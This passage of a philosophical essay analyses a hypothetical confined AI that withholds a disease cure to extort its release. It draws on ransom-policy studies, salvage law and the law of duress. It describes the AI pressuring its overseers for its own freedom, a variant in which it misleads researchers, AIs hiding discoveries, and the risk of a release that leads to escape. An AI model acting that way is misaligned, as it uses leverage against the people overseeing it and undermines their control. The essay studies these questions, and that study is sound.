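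A few cases like this could be coincidence. The main statistical evidence for refusing comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The researchers compared the United States and Britain, which say they make no concessions, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries known for making them. They identified points at which the rate of kidnappings changed, and estimated how much kidnappers' past success in negotiations raised the number of later kidnappings. Between 2001 and 2013, success led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Between 1978 and 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) quotes Sandler as saying that a government that gives in is "essentially trading one for one".

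The United States and the ten countries known for conceding to kidnappers differ less than their reputations suggest. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of American cases from 2001 to 2013, compared with 23.8% in those ten countries. Other governments or private parties may have made some of the concessions in the American cases.

On deterrence, by contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The think tank's researchers used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British hostages and 25%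 of the Americans.

We can't tell from these counts how many Americans the kidnappers would have taken if Washington had paid. The counts also don't account for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places. Some of the Americans' worse treatment may reflect the kidnappers' hatred of the United States.

The two results may be partly compatible. Jenkins thinks kidnappers mostly take whichever foreigners they can reach. If so, a French ransom could encourage a group whose next victim is American, and paying would lead to more kidnappings without putting the citizens of paying countries at greater risk than other foreigners. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Brandt and colleagues also found that concessions increased kidnappings of the conceding countries' own citizens. Jenkins says the disagreement needs more detailed analysis. He thinks there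 is better evidence that paying encourages kidnapping than that refusing deters it, and that catching the kidnappers reduces it most.

### Would refusal deter an AI?

According to Jenkins, a policy of refusal might not deter kidnappers, because they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may have other aims that refusal doesn't frustrate.

The guards can tell the AI their policy, but getting it to believe them is harder. In the 1980s, the United States secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, despite its official policy. An AI that had studied people closely might likewise predict that the guards would give in once enough patients had died.

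If the AI believes them, refusal could deter it better than it deters kidnappers. Terrorists whose demands fail still get publicity, whereas the AI in the standard case gets nothing. But the AI risks almost nothing by asking, while kidnappers risk prison or death, so even a small hope of success gives it a reason to try. The guards could make asking riskier by retraining any AI that makes such a demand, the equivalent of catching the kidnappers. But other AIs might then learn to hide their discoveries.

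Whether the guards may refuse also depends on what an AI would do if it gave up on bargaining. Deterring a kidnapper protects people who would otherwise have become hostages, but the patients are ill whether or not the AI makes a demand. In the standard case, an AI that saw no point in bargaining would stay silent, and the patients would die anyway. Deterrence helps patients much more in the changed-terms case, because an AI with no hope of a deal would presumably go on answering questions. It may help most in the obstruction case, where the AI is most like a kidnapper because it creates the need that gives it power. An AI that expected the guards to refuse would have less reason to mislead researchers.

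The percentages from kidnappings don't apply to AIs. A group that receives a ransom can spend it on the next kidnapping, but an AI that has been freed doesn't need to demand release again. The guards would instead have to worry about other AIs learning from its success. If those AIs are copies of the same model, they will probably reason similarly, and the lesson could spread faster than it does among kidnappers.

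So a policy of refusal has a real but uncertain benefit, and it harms hostages or patients now. Guards who let 3.65 million people die for the sake of deterrence would need much better evidence than the studies of ransoms provide, because far more lives are at risk than when a government refuses to free a few prisoners.

### Between yes and no

States can face a related problem when another government uses migrants as leverage. Daniel Sharp, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2025), asks whether states can resist this migration blackmail while protecting migrants. If a government threatens to push migrants across a neighbour's border unless the neighbour pays it, the neighbour could refuse and let the migrants in, which would protect them and remove much of the other government's leverage. The guards can't protect the patients so directly, because they can't cure them by themselves,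 but they can look for ways to help them without releasing the AI.

Guards who have ruled out release can still talk to the AI and ask what else it wants. Jenkins notes that American officials have long argued over the difference between making no concessions, refusing to negotiate and refusing to communicate at all.

They could then make a smaller concession. In 1971, kidnappers in Turkey demanded $400,000 and the broadcast of a manifesto in return for four American airmen. The Turkish government agreed only to broadcast a summary. The airmen survived, but this doesn't show that the broadcast worked, because the kidnappers let the airmen go when they feared being surrounded. The American government has generally treated publicity as an acceptable concession.

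For the AI, the equivalent might be some computing time or a promise not to delete it for disclosing the cure. If extra computing time created a 1 in 100,000 chance of an escape that killed everyone, trading it for the cure would cause 80,000 deaths on average and save 3.65 million lives. The guards would have a strong case for accepting. However, guerrillas in Brazil later won the release of far more prisoners than they did at first, so the guards should consider what the AI, or another one, would ask for next.

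The guards could also make a counter-offer, promising independent safety tests in return for the cure now, with more freedom each time the AI passed. This would follow Bostrom's advice to slow down at the last stage, though the tests in his model can only separate "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones. They couldn't show that the risk was below 1 in 2,200. The AI in our case will reject anything less than release, because we stipulated that it keeps to its condition. But the guards may not know that until they ask, and they would lose very little by asking.

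Publicly funded research on the disease doesn't depend on the AI, and it would save 365,000 lives for each year sooner that it produced an independent cure. If it reduced the wait from ten years to two, it would save 2.92 million people, 80% of those the AI's cure would have saved. It would also weaken the AI's bargaining position. A programme that cost $36.5 billion and brought the cure forward by one year would spend $100,000 for each life saved.

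Money can pay for better data and for more early trials in humans, which Teslo recommends. It can't speed up everything, since researchers still have to wait to see whether patients recover. It could also pay for a second AI, as long as its developers had good reason to think it wouldn't make the same demand. Governments could prepare hospitals and factories in advance, which would save time whoever found the cure.

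### Must guards who refuse try the alternatives?

Guards who refuse because release is dangerous can't give the same reason for failing to fund research, which doesn't carry that danger. Their permission to refuse to be used doesn't excuse them either, because the AI isn't using them when they pay other people to look for a cure. If they have the money, or can get it from a government, they have the ordinary duty to rescue people at a reasonable cost. Refusing to release the AI makes that duty more urgent, because they have turned down the quickest way to save the patients.

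Smaller concessions are less clearly required. Even a small one rewards the AI for withholding the cure, so guards who have good evidence that refusal deters other AIs could reasonably refuse. Without such evidence, they would be letting people die to prevent a harm that may not exist. If the AI wanted only an hour of computing time and the guards could supply it safely, a refusal would be very hard to defend to the patients' families.

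Each guard's duty depends on what that guard can do. A night-shift guard can't set up a research programme, but can tell people with the power to do so that a cure exists and what the AI wants in return. The laboratory's directors and the government can do more, so they have greater duties.

In the wronged-prisoner case, the guards also have to reduce the wrong they are doing to the AI, whether or not it hands over the cure. If it is too dangerous to release, they could still make its confinement less harsh and have someone independent review the confinement regularly. They owe the AI these things, so they shouldn't withhold them to bargain for the cure.

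## If the guards agree, are they excused, and does their promise bind them?

Suppose the guards promise to release the AI as soon as they have the cure. The AI sends the formula, doctors start treating patients, and the guards begin to wonder whether they have to keep their promise.

Hobbes would probably have told the guards to keep their word. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", and he thought that someone who promises a thief money to save his own life owes the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with a view he seems to share with Aquinas, that people who act from fear still act voluntarily. But Hobbes added that the debt to the thief lasts only until the civil law cancels it, and modern law usually does. A contract made under duress, or illegitimate pressure, is generally voidable, which means it stands unless the victim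 cancels it in good time.

Hobbes also thought that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will follow, unless some power can punish a breach. The AI has taken this risk by performing first, and no court would hear its complaint, because an AI isn't a legal person. Contract law therefore can't settle what the guards owe it. But judges have spent centuries deciding which extorted promises people should keep, and their reasons may also apply to the guards' promise.

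### What makes pressure illegitimate?

Threats of violence are the easiest to classify. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), Armstrong threatened to kill Barton, a business associate, unless Barton signed an agreement. The threats were veiled, and some came in anonymous phone calls (Shavell 2007, *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention*). The Privy Council let Barton escape the agreement because the threats were one of his reasons for signing, even though he might have signed for business reasons anyway.

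The AI hasn't threatened violence, so its proposal is closer to what English lawyers call economic duress. Lennox-King, in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard*, explains the test through a dispute over the ship Universe Sentinel. Union workers boycotted it, so no tug would help it leave port until the owners signed a contract. The House of Lords held that the pressure must be illegitimate and leave the victim no practical choice. Later judges added that the pressure must be at least a significant cause of the contract, which is stricter than the rule in Barton's case. Guards who released the AI mainly because they thought it was safe might not meet that condition.

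A threat to do something unlawful is almost always illegitimate, and a threat to do something lawful can be too, depending on the demand. Blackmailers, for example, are often free to reveal a secret but not to charge for keeping it. English and American law impose no general duty to rescue strangers, so a person in the AI's position could probably stay silent lawfully. A court would therefore have to look at what the person had asked for. According to Shavell, American courts may cancel a contract regardless of its price if the threat was to commit a crime or a civil wrong, or to act in bad faith. With other improper threats, the result may depend on whether the terms were fair.

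### "£1,000 or no rope"

The court cases closest to the AI's proposal are about rescue at sea. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), a ship was dragging her anchor towards another vessel in Holyhead harbour. The master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master agreed. The court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200. Like the AI in the standard case, the tug's master hadn't caused the danger and threatened only to withhold his help.

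*The Medina* (1876) is closer in one respect, because lives depended on the bargain. A ship with 550 passengers ran aground in the Red Sea, and the captain of the only steamer nearby refused to take them to their destination for less than £4,000. The Court of Appeal thought the stranded ship's captain had been practically compelled to agree, since he was responsible for the passengers. It reduced the payment to £1,800.

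The US Supreme Court case *Post et al. v. Jones et al* (1856) concerned rescuers who bought from the ship they were rescuing. The whaling ship Richmond had run onto rocks near the Bering Strait in August 1849, with winter expected within about three weeks and the nearest safe port 5,000 miles away. Three other whalers could take the crew and some of the oil. One of their captains said he would take oil only if it was "put up and sold at auction". At the auction, one ship bid $1 a barrel, the other two bid 75 cents, and the Richmond itself sold for $5.

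The buyers argued that the sale was better for everyone than a total loss. The Supreme Court replied that this argument "would justify every sale to a salvor" (someone who rescues ships or cargo). It declared the sale invalid and treated the buyers as salvors, who could keep half the value of what they had saved. It also awarded them payment for carrying the owners' half from the Sandwich Islands, now Hawaii, to New York.

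Courts don't reduce every high price. In *The Elfrida* (1898), the court enforced a $22,000 contract to free a ship that had run aground, with payment due only on success. The ship was in no immediate danger, and those acting for the ship had considered several bids before accepting one.

| Case | Agreed price | Court's award |
|---|---|---|
| *The Medina* | £4,000 | £1,800 |
| *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* | £1,000 | £200 |
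| *Magnolia Petroleum*, a one-day tow of a helpless barge | $15,000 | $1,700 |
| *Post v. Jones* | Oil at 75 cents to $1 a barrel | Half the value, plus freight |
| *The Elfrida* | $22,000 | $22,000 |

In the traditional salvage cases, courts didn't set aside a bargain for pressure alone unless the terms were also unfair, because nearly everyone who needs a rescue is under pressure. Lennox-King thinks this rule can be too lenient on rescuers. If the steamer's captain had demanded £2,000 and threatened to abandon the passengers, a court applying ordinary contract law might have cancelled the deal because of the threat, while a salvage court would probably have upheld it. An AI that demanded an hour of computing time for the cure would be in that captain's position.

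### What would the AI's £200 be?

To set a fair reward, courts consider the value of what the rescuer saved, the danger, and the skill, labour and time involved. The AI saved something enormously valuable and showed great skill, but it took no risk, and sending the formula took hardly any work. That might still justify a generous reward. The $1,700 in *Magnolia Petroleum* was about three times the normal daily rate for towing. Shavell explains that generosity makes sense because nobody will attempt a rescue if courts set the reward below its real cost, and because rescuers also need a reason to keep boats ready and look for ships in trouble.

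A judge can reduce a promised £1,000 to £200, but can't order a fifth of the AI's release. The guards would have to compensate the AI with something else, such as computing time or protection against deletion. They also can't cancel the deal and give the AI nothing. When a court cancels a sale of land, the buyer returns the land and the seller returns the money. When it cancels a towing contract, the shipowner can't return the tow, so he pays a fair price for it. The guards can't return the cure, so by the same reasoning they should give the AI something for it.

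In the obstruction case, by contrast, an AI that misled researchers in order to sell the cure would get nothing under Shavell's rule. He argues that when one party creates the emergency, courts should cancel the contract outright, because any payment would encourage that party to do it again. He gives the example of the Omaha Claim Club, whose members put a rope around a landowner's neck and dunked him in the Missouri River until he signed over his land.

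The changed-terms case resembles a dispute over an existing contract. In *Alaska Packers* (1902), a fishing crew in a remote part of Alaska threatened to quit unless their pay for the summer rose from $50 to $100. Nobody could replace them in time, so the employer agreed, but the court refused to enforce the increase. By the same reasoning, an AI that had been answering questions for nothing would get nothing extra. However, courts do sometimes enforce a higher price when costs rise unexpectedly, as they did for an ice supplier after a mild winter. The AI may also never have promised to keep answering questions, which would weaken the comparison.

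Modern rescuers usually avoid these arguments by signing a standard contract, Lloyd's Open Form, which leaves the price blank. Arbitrators in London set the price after the rescue, when nobody is in danger. A laboratory could adopt a similar rule before its AI discovered anything, with an independent panel to decide the reward for each discovery. The AI in our case would turn this down, but another might accept if it trusted the panel. Tug crews have some reason to trust Lloyd's system because, as Lennox-King notes, the committee that developed the form included people from the salvage industry as well as shipowners and insurers. An AI would have less reason to trust a rule that the laboratory wrote alone.

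### Promising away other people's safety

The master of the Richmond was bargaining with property that belonged to owners on the other side of the world. The Supreme Court accepted that a master may sell a ship and its cargo in some cases of absolute necessity, but not to rescuers who use their power over him to drive a bargain where there is no market or competition. Being in no position to refuse didn't give him authority to sell. Similarly, the guards' need for the cure, however great, doesn't show that they have the right to trade away the public's safety.

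The Richmond's owners still had to give up half of what the rescuers had saved, because they had benefited from the rescue. A salvage award normally can't exceed the value of the property saved, so owners don't pay more than the rescue was worth. The guards could likewise promise the AI a share of what the cure is worth to patients and health services. The harm from releasing the AI has no such limit, and people who will never catch the disease could lose everything they have in return for a cure they don't need.

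If you promise to lend someone your neighbour's car, they may have a complaint against you when it doesn't arrive, but they have no claim to the car. Similarly, the AI might fairly complain that the guards misled it about their authority without being entitled to release.

### Why keep a promise you could cancel?

Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) gives a practical reason for honesty, which is that people may want to make deals with AIs whose goals conflict with their own, and such deals work only if the AIs can believe what people promise. It is already hard for AIs to believe people because developers control what an AI sees and remembers, and often test it with invented scenarios. One of Finnveden's suggestions is that developers could reserve a special phrase for statements they guarantee to be true.

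If the guards take the cure and break their promise, the next AI with a cure might insist on release first, or say nothing about it. If that distrust delayed a similar cure by a month, 30,000 people would die. This reason to keep the promise applies even if it's impossible to wrong an AI, since it depends only on how later AIs would react.

But later AIs might be able to distinguish guards who cheat on a fair bargain from guards who cancel an extorted one. Salvage crews didn't stop rescuing ships when courts began cutting their prices, presumably because they could still expect good pay. If the guards refuse release but give a fair reward and explain why, they may keep most of their credibility. Keeping the promise also has a drawback, because it shows other AIs that withholding a cure works.

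Finnveden's argument may matter more before the guards promise anything. If they know that they won't open the door, they should say so and offer what they are willing to give. But a lie could save millions of patients, and most of us would lie to a kidnapper to save one hostage, so it is hard to insist that the guards must never lie. Still, the lie might work only once, and patients with other diseases may need the next AI to believe the guards.

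If the guards promised sincerely and then found new evidence of danger, they have a much better excuse for hesitating. In the standard case, they probably shouldn't release an AI that they have good reason to think is more dangerous than the disease, whatever they promised. In the wronged-prisoner case, the guards can't plead duress to avoid releasing the AI, because they owed it release before they promised. Only the danger to others could justify a delay.

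### Three guards who opened the door

Suppose a guard keeps the promise and the AI then kills people. Even if the promise was voidable, that doesn't show that the guard has an excuse. According to *Coercion and coercive offers*, Wertheimer makes the point that facts which invalidate a confession may not relieve someone of responsibility for a coerced act. Similarly, in English law, a threat to reveal an affair won't excuse a crime, but a contract signed to keep the affair secret may well be voidable.

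Three guards might release the AI for different reasons. The first studies the evidence, reasonably concludes that the risk is one in a million, and releases the AI to save the patients. The second believes that release is too dangerous, but after weeks of phone calls from dying patients he breaks down and releases it. The third finds the AI charming and releases it without waiting for the safety team's report.

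The first guard was justified on the evidence she had, so she doesn't need an excuse, even though the result was terrible. The third guard chose badly. Frankfurt's 1973 essay matters most for the second guard. Frankfurt thought a threat takes away responsibility only if it creates a desire so strong that the victim can't resist it. A bank clerk who calmly hands over the money because it isn't worth dying for has made a sensible choice, and he is responsible for it, although nobody should blame him.

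It is hard to know whether the second guard couldn't resist. If he would have waited ten minutes for a colleague to arrive, he probably could have resisted. Frankfurt's account also doesn't fit pressure on the conscience well. He thought people who give in to threats act on a motive they would rather not be moved by, but many guards would be proud to be moved by concern for the sick. The second guard might be ashamed only that his concern for these patients drove out his concern for everyone else.

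### Duress or necessity?

In criminal law, duress usually excuses people who give in to a threat, while necessity, in its textbook form, justifies breaking the law to prevent something worse. English courts don't always distinguish between the two. They allow a defence of duress when someone commits a crime because of a threat of death or serious injury, and a sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same. The danger must generally be to the defendant, close family or someone the defendant could reasonably feel responsible for. The courts also recognise "duress of circumstances", where the danger doesn't have to come from a threat. Neither kind of duress is a defence to murder.

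The AI hasn't threatened to injure anyone, so a guard who broke the law by releasing it would have to base his defence on the danger from the disease. Even then, patients he has never met may not count as people he is responsible for, unless his job is to look after them. The defence of necessity suits the first guard much better. It doesn't require her to have been frightened, and a stranger's life can count for as much as her daughter's. But she must have been preventing the greater harm, and courts have been reluctant to let people make that judgment for themselves, especially when innocent people may die as a result.

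The second guard can't easily plead necessity, because he thought release was the greater harm. He would have to plead duress, which may not cover him because the patients were strangers. He could therefore have a good moral excuse that a court wouldn't accept. The third guard has neither defence.

English courts also refuse the defence of duress to people who join violent gangs and should have expected to come under pressure. Taking a job as a guard isn't like joining a gang, so this rule shouldn't count against the second guard. But his employers could have foreseen that the AI would bargain and that patients would call. If they left him alone with the only key for weeks, they are to blame for that, whether or not he could have held out.
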